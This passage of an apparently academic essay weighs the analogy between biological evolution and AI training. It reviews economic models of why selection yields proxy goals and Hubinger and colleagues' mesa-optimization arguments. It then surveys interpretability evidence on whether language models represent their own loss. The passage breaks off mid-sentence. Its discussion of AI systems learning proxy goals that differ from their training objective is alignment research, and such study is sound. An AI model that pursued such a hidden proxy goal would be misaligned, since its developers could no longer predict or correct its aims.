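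Some critics of the analogy between evolution and AI training doubt that evolution had a single target. What selection favors depends on the environment. For example, long fur helps an animal in a cold climate but is a burden in a warm one. Selection favors bacteria that make a toxin and its antidote in some conditions, and bacteria that save the energy needed to make them in others. Such reversals can be fast. *Realization of ongoing evolutionary adaptation in the field* lists populations that adapted to metals in soil, predators, drought or herbicides within 5 to 20 generations. On this view, "maximize inclusive fitness" is a summary that biologists apply afterward to many different pressures, and no single objective shaped the human mind throughout its evolution.

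One could reply that leaving more descendants was an advantage in all these cases, and only the means changed. A single rule, such as "grow long fur if it is cold and short fur if it is warm", can cover several environments, and animals do evolve such rules. In *From fitness to utility*, the philosopher Kim Sterelny describes male cuttlefish that guard resources when they are large and imitate females when they are small. An objective in AI training can also stay fixed while the means change. The Go program AlphaGo needed different tactics against different opponents, but its training always rewarded winning.

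The critics argue that AlphaGo's training scored every game the same way, by its result, which could push the program toward one goal, whereas selection acted on ancestors who had no concept of fitness and gave them a mixture of appetites and habits. This seems right about the origin of human motives, and it makes humans a less clear counterexample than Yudkowsky suggests, since they may never have had a fixed objective to abandon. It also makes them a worse guide to next-token training, which uses the same formula throughout. But a motive that had good results in one environment can still have bad results in another, whether selection had one target or many.

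### Executing adaptations and maximizing fitness

The anthropologist Donald Symons, and later John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, who helped found evolutionary psychology, argued that organisms execute adaptations instead of maximizing fitness. An adaptation is a mechanism that became common because it helped ancestors reproduce, and it keeps operating whether or not it still has that effect. People today therefore can't be expected to behave in whatever way would give them the most descendants. Explaining their behavior requires identifying the mechanisms behind it and the conditions that shaped those mechanisms.

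Pacific salmon swim up dangerous rivers, spawn once and die. Sterelny explains that ancestors who saved energy for a second attempt did worse, because they were unlikely to survive to make it. He suspects that salmon in safe rivers would not start spreading their breeding over several years. The fish follow a strategy that suited their ancestors' rivers and cannot check whether it suits their own.

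Behavioral ecologists, who study how behavior suits an animal's circumstances, model organisms as if they maximized fitness. They list an animal's options, estimate how each would affect its reproduction, and predict that it will choose the best one. This method has explained many puzzling behaviors, including some human ones. For example, !Kung women, who traditionally lived by foraging in southern Africa, had to carry young children when their group moved, and a mother could not care for a second child until the first could travel unassisted. In models that weigh this cost against the benefit of more births, the long gaps between children are an adaptive choice.

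Sterelny stresses that such models do not describe conscious thought. !Kung women do not plan to maximize their surviving grandchildren, but they do want well-fed and well-behaved children, and achieving that tends to increase their fitness. The models therefore assume that what people want correlates with fitness in the setting under study. In the terms of Hubinger and colleagues, fitness may be a good description of the women's behavioral objective even if none of them pursues it.

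The behavioral ecologists' best reply to the adaptation-execution view is that human behavior is too flexible to be a set of old routines. Among the Meriam, an Indigenous people of the Torres Strait between Australia and New Guinea, men gain status by hunting turtles with store-bought equipment. This custom may be quite new, so selection has probably not had time to favor turtle hunting in particular. If it increases the hunters' fitness, it does so because they learned what brings status in their community. A defender of Symons, Tooby and Cosmides can accept this and say that learning and the desire for status are themselves adaptations. The two sides then agree about the mechanism and disagree mainly about how reliably it still leads to high fitness.

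That reliability seems to depend on the society. Sterelny observes that researchers have gained real insight into small traditional societies by modeling people as fitness maximizers, but have hardly used such models to explain behavior in large modern societies, except perhaps how people choose mates.

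## Why long causal chains favor proxy goals, and what short ones imply

Causal distance has several components, and next-token loss is closer to behavior than reproductive success is on some of them, but not all. The table compares the two for a network that trains on fixed text.

| Component | Next-token loss | Reproductive success |
|---|---|---|
| Steps from behavior to score | A few lines of arithmetic | Finding food, surviving, mating and raising young |
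| Delay | None in which the network could act | Months to years, and longer for inclusive fitness |
| Noise | The next token varies, but the training program can score any other output against it | Luck in survival and breeding hides the effect of a behavior |
| What the system observes | The preceding text, and the actual token one position later, but never the loss | Food, mates and young, but not how many young a different behavior would have produced |
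| What the system influences | Its probabilities, and through them the loss | Many of the events between behavior and offspring |

Far fewer steps, and much less delay and noise, separate a network's behavior from its next-token loss than separate an animal's behavior from its reproductive success. The loss is not clearly easier to observe, because a network never receives its loss as input, while an animal can at least see its young. An animal also influences more of the path from its behavior to reproductive success, so there are more things along the way that it could come to want.

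A *proxy goal* is something a system pursues that correlated with a high score during training or selection but is not the score itself. A taste for sweet food is one example. Explanations of why selection produces proxy goals rely on different components of the distance between behavior and the objective, so a shorter causal chain may remove some reasons for proxies and leave others.

### What an agent has reason to control

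A causal influence diagram shows an agent's decision, the utility the agent tries to maximize, and the other variables that matter, with arrows from causes to their direct effects. *Agent Incentives* (2021) uses these diagrams to work out which variables an agent would use its decision to control. An agent can have an incentive to control a variable only if it lies on a path of arrows leading from the decision to the utility.

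*The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the rule with a lecturer who wants students to do well on a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. The decision affects attendance, which affects test results, so the lecturer has an incentive to control attendance. Illness also affects attendance, but the lecturer has no incentive to control it because putting a lecture online doesn't change who is ill. To define a control incentive, the paper supposes that one variable takes the value it would have had under a different decision, while the actual decision stays the same. The agent has a control incentive on that variable if, under every optimal policy, this change would alter its expected utility in some situation that can arise.

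Shortening a causal path can remove an incentive. *Agent Incentives* describes a program that recommends posts and is rewarded for clicks. Its recommendations can change users' opinions, which affect what they click on, so it has an incentive to change those opinions. Designers could instead reward it for clicks predicted by a model of users' original opinions. The path from recommendations to reward would then bypass users' changed opinions, which would remove the incentive. The paper's diagrams show where an incentive is possible, but not which of two incentives is stronger.

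Finding stored food, surviving the winter and attracting a mate all link a chickadee's behavior to its reproductive success. An agent in its place that wanted offspring could have an incentive to control all three. In next-token training on fixed text, the loss depends directly on the network's probabilities and the actual next token, and the probabilities don't affect the token. Even a predictor that pursued low loss would therefore have no incentive to control the text.

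These diagrams take the agent's utility as given, so they explain why an animal that wanted offspring would look for food as a means to having them, but not why animals want food for its own sake.

### When it helps to value an action for itself

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people want anything besides successful descendants. In their model, an animal can accept or reject an option, such as a chance to eat. It succeeds with probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects, where success means something like surviving long enough to reproduce. Both probabilities vary between situations. A rival guarding the food can lower p, and a drought can lower q by making it dangerous to go without.

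The animal receives a noisy signal about each probability, s_p and s_q, and turns both signals into estimates using a single rule, φ. It gets a utility of 1 from success, 0 from failure, and an extra utility y from the act of accepting. It therefore accepts when

y + φ(s_p) > φ(s_q)

Samuelson and Swinkels write Δ for the true difference p − q, and δ for the animal's estimate of that difference, φ(s_p) − φ(s_q). The animal accepts when δ is greater than −y, but it would do best to accept whenever Δ is greater than zero. Animals with different values of y succeed at different rates, and selection favors the value that leads to the most successes. Proposition 1 in their paper states that this value satisfies

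E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

When δ = −y, the animal is indifferent between accepting and rejecting. If accepting is in fact better on average in those cases, a slightly higher y would tip the animal toward accepting and increase its chance of success. If accepting is worse, a lower y would help. The best y is the one at which neither change helps. (The proof assumes that Δ does not fall, on average, as the animal's estimate of it rises.)

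So y = 0 is best only if E[Δ | δ = 0] = 0. In other words, an animal does best to value outcomes alone only if accepting and rejecting are equally good, on average, when they seem equally good to it. Its errors in other cases don't matter, because a small change in y would not alter those choices. For example, suppose the true difference averages 0.1 + 0.5δ for a given δ, and δ averages 0.6. The true difference then averages 0.4 overall, so the animal overestimates the benefit of accepting on average. But when it judges the options equal, accepting is better by 0.1 on average. The best y is 0.2, which makes the animal accept even more often.

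In another of Samuelson and Swinkels's examples, p is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, and the animal observes it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the animal's signal about q is an uninformative random number between 0 and 1. The animal takes both signals at face value. If its estimate of p exceeds its estimate of q by t, the true difference averages 1/6 + t/2. Setting this average to zero at t = −y gives y = 1/3.

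The animal's chance of success for a given y between 0 and 1 is

1/3 + ∫₀¹ (p − 1/3) × min(1, p + y) dp

Here min(1, p + y) is the probability that the animal accepts at a given p. The formula gives these results:

| Animal | Wrongly rejects | Wrongly accepts | Succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values only success (y = 0) | 22.2% | 5.6% | 50.0% |
| Also values accepting (y = 1/3) | 5.6% | 16.7% | 52.5% |
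| Knows that q is 1/3 | 0% | 0% | 55.6% |

An animal that values only success does no better than one that accepts every time. Valuing the act of accepting recovers a little under half of what the animal loses by not knowing q.

Selection could in principle improve the animal's beliefs instead. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that an animal that used Bayes' rule correctly in every situation would need to value only success. They assume that selection can't achieve this, because it can't produce a separate way of forming beliefs for each kind of situation. One rule might happen to make y = 0 best when q is 1/3, but it would fail for other values of q. If the animal takes its signals at face value, the best y is 1 − 2q, which is zero only when q is 1/2.

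An action needs no extra utility for benefits that the animal already understands. Samuelson and Swinkels note that people who like sex, and know which behavior leads to it, need no separate taste for courtship. On this view, proxy goals belong at the point in the causal chain where an animal's understanding ends. Better information usually reduces the optimal amount of extra utility, but Samuelson and Swinkels also construct a case in which an animal is better informed in one of two situations and needs extra utility only in that one.

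Feedback also matters. They compare a swamp where each visit carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite and otherwise has no noticeable effect with a mushroom that has a 2 in 1,000 chance of killing whoever eats it and otherwise makes them very sick. The mushroom is more dangerous each time, but the sickness usually serves as a warning. Someone who wrongly believes the swamp is safe may keep crossing it until a snake kills them. This could explain why people fear snakes more than mushrooms, even when they have good evidence that a particular swamp has no snakes.

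### What ancestors' experience adds

Proxy goals can be useful even to an agent that reasons perfectly. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (Rayo and Robson, 2012, preliminary draft) uses a metaphor for the long-run result of selection, in which nature is an employer that chooses its worker's utility function. Selection can shape utility to reflect facts that stay constant for many generations, such as the fact that fatty food provides energy, but only the individual can find out where the food is today.

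If individuals also had the ancestral information that selection reflects, wanting offspring would be enough. Alternatively, if utility could depend on all of an individual's local information about their situation, selection could attach a utility of 1 to the best action in each situation and 0 to every other action, which would make the individual an automaton. Rayo and Robson think neither case describes humans. In the case they consider realistic, individuals lack the ancestral information, and their utility does not depend on their local information. Under some assumptions about how fitness depends on actions, individuals still make the best possible choice if their utility equals fitness plus a term that depends on the action. Rayo and Robson also prove that fitness alone is almost never the best utility function.

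In their simplest example, fitness is greatest when an action x matches an unknown number σ. The ancestral estimate of σ is s, with variance v_s, and the individual's own estimate is t, with variance v_t. The best action is an average of s and t that gives more weight to the more precise estimate. An individual who knows only t will choose it if their utility is

U = −(x − σ)² − (v_t / v_s)(x − s)²

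The first term is fitness and the second is a taste for actions close to s. Suppose s is 10, t is 14, and the individual's estimate has three times the variance of the ancestral one. The individual will choose 11, although 14 would seem best to someone who wanted only offspring. If the individual's own information became extremely precise, the second term would shrink to nothing. Rayo and Robson suggest that this is why hikers on Baffin Island worry more about polar bears than about rivers, although the rivers are more dangerous overall. Hikers often have a good reason to cross a river but rarely have one to approach a polar bear, so it makes sense to leave river crossings to their judgment.

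Robson (2001), in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior*, argues that an individual has too few offspring to learn from its own results what leads to offspring. He describes an individual that repeatedly chooses between two unfamiliar sources of food. It does better if it judges them by how much they yield, using an inherited sense of what food is worth, than if it waits to see how many offspring result. That inherited sense reflects the experience of many ancestors.

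Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, compare an individual that learns from how many offspring it produces with one that inherits a preference. Option A produces two offspring with probability 2/3 and one otherwise, while option B produces two with probability 1/3 and one otherwise. The first individual tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more, and chooses at random after a tie. It commits to B a third of the time and averages 14/9 offspring. An individual with an inherited preference for A always chooses A and averages 5/3. With 25 trials of each option, the individual that experiments would make the wrong choice less than 1 percent of the time, but animals don't have that many chances.

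Robson also compares utility to the scoring system in the chess program Deep Blue. The program could not search to the end of most games, so it searched some moves ahead and scored the resulting positions using the remaining pieces and other features. Records of many complete games can show how much each feature contributes to winning. In an endgame simple enough to search to the end, a program doesn't need these scores because it can calculate which moves win.

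### A dispute over what these models imply

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, accept that utility can fill gaps in an animal's predictions. But they object to a conclusion they attribute to Samuelson and Swinkels, that how much an animal enjoys an action is unrelated to how much the action increases its fitness. This would follow only if errors in prediction were also unrelated to fitness. If animals instead underestimate both the benefits of good actions and the harm of bad ones, filling the gaps would make good actions pleasant and bad ones unpleasant. Korb and Brumley also think feelings evolved before prediction, so animals that enjoyed harmful actions would have died out early.

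Korb and Brumley's logical point is sound, but Samuelson and Swinkels make a similar one. They expect actions with a large expected value to have a large utility, and add that the quality of the animal's information also matters. Korb and Brumley's simulations don't settle much either. The correlation between utility and fitness was about −0.012, 0 or 0.012, depending on the animals' initial beliefs and the true chances of success, so it can have either sign, but these values are tiny. Korb and Brumley also kept p and q constant within each run, so the same action was always the better one.

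Two of their other objections are harder to dismiss. The animal in Samuelson and Swinkels's model has no memory, and one that remembered how earlier choices turned out might correct its estimates and rely less on its tastes. The model also counts only an individual's own reproduction, not its effects on relatives. Including relatives would make the objective harder to observe, which would probably strengthen the case for proxies.

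### Proxies as saved computation

Hubinger and colleagues argue that proxy goals can also save a system work. An animal that wanted only to spread its genes would have to figure out how food, injury and friendship affect that aim every time it made a decision. Selection can spare it this reasoning by giving it goals that usually serve its fitness. For example, a child who dislikes pain can focus on avoiding an obstacle without first working out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce their chance of reproducing twenty years later.

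A proxy has to be fairly reliable for this to work, but it doesn't have to be perfect. A system that pursues an imperfect proxy may outperform one that pursues the objective itself, if it uses the computation it saves to make better plans. Hubinger and colleagues expect more pressure toward proxies in complex environments, where there is more work to save and more proxies to choose from. Penalizing a system for the time it spends computing could also increase this pressure.

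Proxy goals may also appear first during training. To pursue a proxy, a system needs a model of how its actions affect the proxy. To pursue the objective through that proxy, it also needs a model of how the proxy affects the objective, which is useless until the first model works. Gradient descent improves each part of a network given the current state of the rest, so Hubinger and colleagues suggest that systems might become competent at pursuing proxies before they start to pursue the objective. This argument, which they call informal, resembles Korb and Brumley's view that feelings evolved before prediction.

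The real objective can be identifiable even when the reward is delayed. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else can turn it on. The timing of the reward shows that it depends on the lamp. But a system that wants to press the button behaves the same way as one that wants the lamp to be on, and selection acts only on behavior, so it can't favor the system with the right goal.

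### The cost of specifying fitness

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that describing a proxy may take less information than describing the objective. The difference is largest when a system's input reveals little about the objective, as when early humans' senses gave them little information about their genes. Many proxies fit the training data and few goals match the objective everywhere, so the simplest goal that performs well is likely to be a proxy.

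Samuelson and Swinkels use nutrition to show how large the difference could be. If some people like carrots slightly more than others do, selection can adjust the taste according to who reproduces, however complicated the effects of carrots are. To replace the taste with knowledge, selection would have to build a brain that understands vitamin A, how it affects the body, and how those effects influence reproduction. Samuelson and Swinkels estimate that a fairly complete account of basic grammar would take a couple of dozen pages. A summary of what scientists know about nutrition would take thousands, and they suspect it would still be a worse guide than people's tastes.

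The alignment researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner make a related argument that selection could not have favored humans who valued inclusive fitness, because no ancestral human had the concept. Without it, people could not have differed in how much they valued inclusive fitness, so selection would have had no variation to act on. The human case would then be weak evidence about a system that does have a concept of its training objective.

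One objection is that ancestral humans had something close to the concept of inclusive fitness. They presumably recognized their relatives, knew that sex could lead to children, and could want a large family. A strong desire for as many surviving descendants as possible would have come close to a desire for inclusive fitness, without requiring any knowledge of genes. If such a desire had been more effective than a mixture of hunger, lust and affection, selection could have strengthened it. So the missing concept can explain why humans don't pursue inclusive fitness exactly, but it doesn't fully explain why they don't pursue a close approximation.

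The economic models help to explain this because they don't assume that the animal lacks a concept of reproductive success. The animal in Samuelson and Swinkels's model already values reproductive success, and it does better if it also values eating. In Rayo and Robson's model, utility includes fitness as well as the extra term. But the models predict an animal that wants offspring and also wants food for its own sake, not one that is indifferent to offspring. They therefore explain why humans have proxy goals better than they explain why some people have no interest in having children.

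### What a short path changes

None of these works analyzes next-token training, so applying their arguments to it requires inference. The argument about noise is the easiest to apply. Selection may have to give animals a preference for food because they can't gather enough evidence about reproduction. Next-token training provides plenty of evidence about the loss, so this reason for favoring a proxy doesn't apply.

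Samuelson and Swinkels's argument also depends on errors in belief that selection can't correct. Suppose a predictor that pursues low loss gives a token a probability of 0.9 in contexts where it comes next 70 percent of the time, and only one other token is possible. Its loss averages 0.76 nats, but would average 0.61 if it reported 0.7. Training could lower the reported probability to 0.7 by giving the predictor a taste for caution, much as selection gave Samuelson and Swinkels's animal a taste for eating. But gradient descent can also correct the belief itself in these contexts, without making the predictor more cautious elsewhere.

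Log loss is a *proper scoring rule*, meaning that its expected value is best when a forecaster reports exactly what it believes. Once a network's belief is correct, a preference for caution would therefore only worsen its expected loss. Real networks keep some systematic errors, like those that Cao and colleagues found after training models to follow instructions. Where training fails to correct such errors, a proxy goal could still improve the loss.

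The two arguments from Hubinger and colleagues are also much weaker here. The formula for the loss takes one line, whereas an account of how behavior affects reproduction could take many volumes. A proxy would also save little computation, because a predictor that already has a belief about the next token doesn't need to trace a chain of consequences to find which report minimizes its expected loss. It doesn't know the actual token, but neither does a predictor that pursues a proxy.

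Observability complicates this, because the economic models are about what the agent itself knows. A network that pursued its loss would need an internal stand-in for it, which training would have to produce without the network ever receiving the loss as an input. The loss formula is simple, so this is easier than giving an early human a theory of genetics, but the network doesn't start with the formula either.

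Even with a short path, proxies can also arise because different goals can lead to the same behavior throughout training, as they did for the agent that learned to walk to red doors. A predictor that aimed to state the truth would do well on an accurate encyclopedia but badly on a novel whose narrator lies, so training on both would count against that goal. How many such proxies survive depends on the variety of the text, not on the number of steps between output and loss. Long causal chains can favor proxies again once developers reward a model for the results of long tasks, because the model then has intermediate events to value.

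Even without the reasons for proxies, a network need not have low loss as its goal. Samuelson and Swinkels, and Rayo and Robson, start with an agent that chooses by maximizing utility and ask what its utility should contain. They don't show that selection or training would produce such an agent. Robson gives one reason to expect such agents among animals, which is that values are more compact than rules. With 100 possible foods, an animal would need 4,950 rules to choose correctly between every pair, but only 100 values to rank them. Rayo and Robson similarly doubt that an animal with an immense list of fixed responses could compete with one that draws inferences.

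A network's parameters can compute suitable probabilities for contexts that never appeared in training, so it needs neither a list nor a utility function. In a footnote, Samuelson and Swinkels call their problem trivial if p and q never change, because selection can then reward the right action. In text prediction, the right probabilities change with every context, but the right way to use a belief about the next token is always to report it. Training can build that rule into a network directly, and the result would be a direct predictor, with neither the loss nor a proxy as its goal.

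## Whether networks represent their own loss

The closeness argument assumes that a network can easily form an internal stand-in for its loss. Researchers have looked inside language models for several quantities related to the loss. These quantities differ in what they measure and in when a network could represent them.

### Four quantities related to the loss

| Quantity | What it measures | What would show that a network represents it |
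|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | The entropy of the network's prediction for the next token, which is its expected loss | Researchers can read the entropy from internal states well before the output, on new text |
| Surprise | Minus the logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token it has just received, which is its realized loss one position earlier | Researchers can read the surprise from internal states, even among tokens that are equally rare |
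| In-context error | How badly a temporary model, built from the examples in the input, fits those examples | Internal states change from layer to layer as they would if each layer reduced that error |
| Concept of cross-entropy | The general idea, as textbooks explain it | The model defines the loss correctly and calculates it for new cases |

A network can represent one of these without the others. A model could define cross-entropy correctly without having any internal measure of its own uncertainty, and a small model whose training text never mentioned machine learning could still have an accurate measure of its uncertainty.

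### What a probe shows

Most of the evidence comes from *probes*, simple formulas that researchers fit to a network's internal states. To build a linear probe for entropy, they run the network on a large amount of text. At each token, they record the entropy of the network's prediction along with the network's internal state, which is a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. They then find the weighted sum of those numbers that best approximates the entropy, and test it on new text.

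If a probe can predict next-token entropy from a network's internal state, the state carries usable information about entropy, but later layers may not use it. The probe may also have found something that is only correlated with entropy. For example, predictions are often uncertain after a period, so a probe that only detected periods would beat chance. Success in the last layers is even less informative, because the state there determines the logits, and therefore the entropy, in any network. *Representational Curvature Modulates Behavioral Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a regression that predicts next-token entropy from a single number, the curvature of the model's internal representation. That correlation is ambiguous in the same way, however strong it is.

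Researchers can test whether a network uses a quantity by changing its internal state and checking whether the output changes as expected. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, ran this test on Meta's assistant model Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They grouped the model's internal states by the entropy of its next prediction and averaged the states in each group. The averages formed an orderly curve from low to high entropy, so the entropy was easy to read from the internal states.

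G. and Lindsey then *steered* the model by pushing its states toward the average for a chosen entropy while it ran. If the model used this representation to set its confidence, raising the chosen entropy by one nat should have raised the output's entropy by about one nat. It rose by only 0.011 nats in chats and 0.035 nats on web text, which is good evidence that the model doesn't use this representation to set its confidence. But they tested only eight contexts of each type and steered only layers 4 to 20 of 80, so the representation may matter in later layers. It may also have another use, such as helping with later tokens.

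### Neurons that regulate confidence

Other parts of a network do control entropy. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) studied neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small that have large output weights but hardly change any logit relative to the others. Training penalizes large weights, so these *entropy neurons* are presumably useful.

Entropy neurons work through a rescaling step called LayerNorm. Before the network computes its logits, it divides its final state by that state's standard deviation. Entropy neurons add to the state in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. This increases the standard deviation, so the division shrinks the parts of the state that do affect the logits, and the logits move closer together.

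Halving the logits 2, 1 and 0 changes the probabilities from 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 to 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186. The order of the tokens stays the same, but the entropy rises from 0.83 to 1.02 nats. The loss rises by 0.27 nats if the first token comes next and falls by 0.73 nats if the third does. Stolfo and colleagues observed the same trade-off in GPT-2 Small, where one entropy neuron slightly increased the loss on correct predictions and prevented much larger losses on confident mistakes.

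Stolfo and colleagues tested this mechanism by fixing each neuron's activity at its average and measuring how much the loss changed, with and without letting the rescaling step respond. The rescaling step's response made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for six entropy neurons it accounted for a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They found similar neurons in several other families of models with up to 7 billion parameters.

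Stolfo and colleagues also gave GPT-2 Small passages of 100 tokens followed by an exact copy. The model becomes very confident during the copy because it can look up what came next the first time. When they kept one entropy neuron from rising above its average level in the first half, entropy during the copy fell by up to 70 percent, so the neuron normally lowers the model's confidence. Its activity dropped when they disabled the attention components that detect repetition.

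An entropy neuron affects the loss but doesn't need an estimate of it. This neuron seems to respond to a signal that text is repeating. Training could build in a rule such as "when text repeats, be a little less confident" because it reduces the average loss, and a direct predictor could follow that rule.

### Ignorance and open-ended text

A prediction can be uncertain because the network lacks knowledge or because the text could continue in many ways. *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with two unfinished sentences about a Swedish lake. Only one country fits after "Vänern is the largest lake in", so a network that is uncertain there is missing a fact. After "Vänern is", even a network with perfect knowledge would be uncertain.

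The two cases correspond to two parts of the average loss, which equals the entropy of the source plus the divergence between the source's probabilities and the network's. More knowledge can reduce only the divergence. A network's own entropy doesn't show how much of the loss comes from each part. If the network gives two countries a probability of 0.5 each, its expected loss is 0.69 nats whether the text always names the same one or names each half the time.

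Nobody knows the true probabilities behind ordinary text, so Ahdritz and colleagues used a larger model as a substitute. When a small model was uncertain about a token and the large one was nearly certain, they counted the small model's uncertainty as missing knowledge. They then trained linear probes on the small model's internal states to predict which tokens fell into this group. In one pairing, the small model had 7 billion parameters and the large one had 65 billion.

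The two models' entropies are strongly correlated, so a probe could do well using only the small model's entropy. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues trained separate probes on tokens where the small model's entropy fell in a narrow band. They also balanced the groups by the preceding token. The probes ranked a randomly chosen "missing knowledge" token above a randomly chosen token from the other group more than 90 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Probes trained on Wikipedia articles still scored more than 80 percent on computer code.

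The small model's states therefore carry information about how much of its loss a better model could avoid, which its output entropy alone doesn't reveal. A second experiment comes closer to showing that this information affects the model's behavior. Ahdritz and colleagues gave the small model a prompt with a possible continuation, then repeated the prompt. They expected the model to copy the continuation more readily when it lacked knowledge. Its tendency to copy helped predict the large model's confidence without any training, although this doesn't show which internal states were responsible.

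Models can also assess whole answers. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had models propose answers and then estimate the probability that each was true. The estimates were fairly accurate across many tasks, and they improved when a model could first look at several of its own answers. The researchers also trained models to predict, before proposing an answer, whether they would know it. The predicted probabilities rose when the prompt included relevant documents or hints, but they were less well calibrated on new kinds of task.

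Confidence in an answer is only loosely related to next-token loss. A model may have high confidence that the capital of France is Paris, but its next-token entropy would still be high if its probability were split between starting the reply with "Paris" and with "The". The training that Kadavath and colleagues added also makes their second result harder to interpret, since it may have taught the models to use information that they previously did not use.

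Probes of a model's internal states can also predict what it will do several tokens later. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (2025) reports that probes could predict, before a model produced any output, whether it would decline to answer a question or break a required format. Since the first token alone doesn't reveal these outcomes, the states carry information about more than the next token. This evidence still comes from probes, and it concerns behaviors that matter to users instead of the loss.

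### Surprise at earlier tokens

G. and Lindsey found that Llama's internal states also carry information about how surprising the latest token was. They calculated surprise with the same formula as the training loss, so in this sense a network can represent its own loss on a token, one position after predicting it.

Unlike the representation of entropy, the representation of surprise affected the output. Steering toward the average state for very surprising tokens increased the entropy of the next prediction, and steering toward the average for unsurprising tokens reduced it. The changes were about as large as the differences in surprise between the chosen averages. The reductions are more convincing than the increases, because steering could make a network more uncertain just by disrupting it. The comparison with entropy is not perfectly matched, because G. and Lindsey steered layers 0 to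 39 for surprise.

They also tested the effect without touching the internal states. They took a fixed context, added one token that the model considered more or less likely, and measured how the entropy of the following prediction changed. If the model's entropy before the added token was H and the surprise of that token was S, the new entropy H′ roughly followed a straight line:

(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + b

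Since entropy is the model's expected loss, S − H measures how much more surprising a token was than the model should have expected. The slope a was similar for the assistant in chats, the assistant on web text, and the base model (which Meta had trained only to predict text) on web text. The constant b was close to zero on web text but strongly negative in chats, where entropy fell even after a token exactly as surprising as expected.

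The base model shows the same slope, so next-token training alone seems enough to make a network more uncertain after a surprise. The network uses its past loss as evidence about the text, which a direct predictor could do.

Training as an assistant also affects how confident a model is on its own text. G. and Lindsey had five assistants answer the same 20 questions and then process one another's answers. Every assistant was more confident on its own answers than on the others'. The gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats in models with about 70 billion parameters and close to zero in models with about 2 billion. The base version of Llama showed almost no gap. A model's own text is less surprising to it, so its response to surprise could explain part of the gap.

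The representations also changed with the source of the text. The directions that tracked entropy and surprise when the assistant processed its own answers were nearly perpendicular to those for text from elsewhere, even when the chat format stayed the same and only the author of the answers changed. A probe that works on web text may therefore fail on a model's own writing, and there may be no single internal quantity that tracks the loss in every setting. Such a quantity seems necessary for a goal of low loss to remain the same goal across settings.

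### Gradient descent inside a network

If a prompt contains a few examples of a task, a language model can often continue the pattern without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (von Oswald et al., 2022) showed that a layer of a simplified transformer can do this with a calculation equivalent to a step of gradient descent.

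Suppose the examples are pairs of numbers, x and y, and the task is to predict y for a new x. The simplest model multiplies x by a number k. For N examples and a step size η, gradient descent on the squared error changes k by

Δk = −(η/N) Σ_i (k x_i − y_i) x_i

Given the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), the right answer for a new x of 3 is 6. If k starts at 0 and η is 0.2, the first step raises k to 1 and gives a prediction of 3. The next two steps give predictions of 4.5 and 5.25.

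An attention layer can produce the first of these predictions without storing k anywhere. It multiplies each y by its own x and by the new x, adds the results, and scales the sum by η/N:

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 3

Attention adds up information from earlier positions, weighted by how well each matches the current one. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, the layer also replaces the stored y values, 2 and 4, with the remaining errors, 1 and 2. The next layer can then apply the same calculation to those errors, which adds 1.5 to the prediction. The network therefore contains the separate errors, but it doesn't have to contain their average square, which the steps reduce.

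Von Oswald and colleagues also trained small transformers on many such tasks. The trained networks transformed the examples in a simple way that made gradient descent considerably faster.

*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) extends the idea to predicting sequences. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize that next-token training itself produces an optimizer inside the network, which they call "mesa-optimization", a term from Hubinger and colleagues. As tokens arrive, the network would fit a temporary model to the sequence so far by reducing an in-context error, then use that model to predict what comes next.

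The in-context error differs from the training loss, which depends on the network's parameters and averages over all the training text. The in-context error depends on a temporary model and covers only the current input. In the example with pairs of numbers, it is also a squared difference instead of the logarithm of a probability. Most importantly, it measures fit to examples the network has already received, so a temporary model that perfectly fits an example containing a typing mistake may predict the next token badly.

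It is also unclear whether large language models learn in context this way. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, distinguish the claim that some transformer can carry out gradient descent on a given task from the claim that ordinary language models do. The experiments they criticize support only the first claim, because the networks in them were trained only on sequences of examples from one family of tasks. Language models learn from natural text, which rarely has that form.

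Shen and colleagues also compared the 2022 construction with the weights of LLaMA-7B, a language model from Meta. At that size, the construction would require more than 99.99 percent of the numbers in some weight matrices to be zero, but in LLaMA-7B far fewer were even close to zero. The same calculation could have few zeros when written in different coordinates, so the comparison is stronger evidence against the construction as written than against gradient descent in general.

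Shen and colleagues' argument from order is stronger. Batch gradient descent gives the same result whatever the order of the examples, because it averages over them. When Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight examples of news classification in ten different orders, its predictions changed, so the model was not doing exact batch gradient descent. But order would also matter if the model processed one example at a time, or if, as in the hypothesis about sequences, the temporary model changed as each token arrived. LLaMA-7B's behavior also differed from that of the same model after actual gradient descent on the examples, in ways that varied with the task and the number of examples.

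Shen and colleagues conclude that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis. A later paper, *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), proposes that transformers with standard softmax attention may learn to classify examples by a related method, kernel gradient descent.

### What the lowest possible loss requires

Probes and steering show what particular networks contain, whereas *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves what any network must distinguish to reach the lowest possible next-token loss.

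The theorem starts with a set of possible states of the world, each of which makes some continuations of a text more likely than others. An encoding keeps some of these states apart and merges others. The lowest average loss that a predictor can reach with a given encoding is

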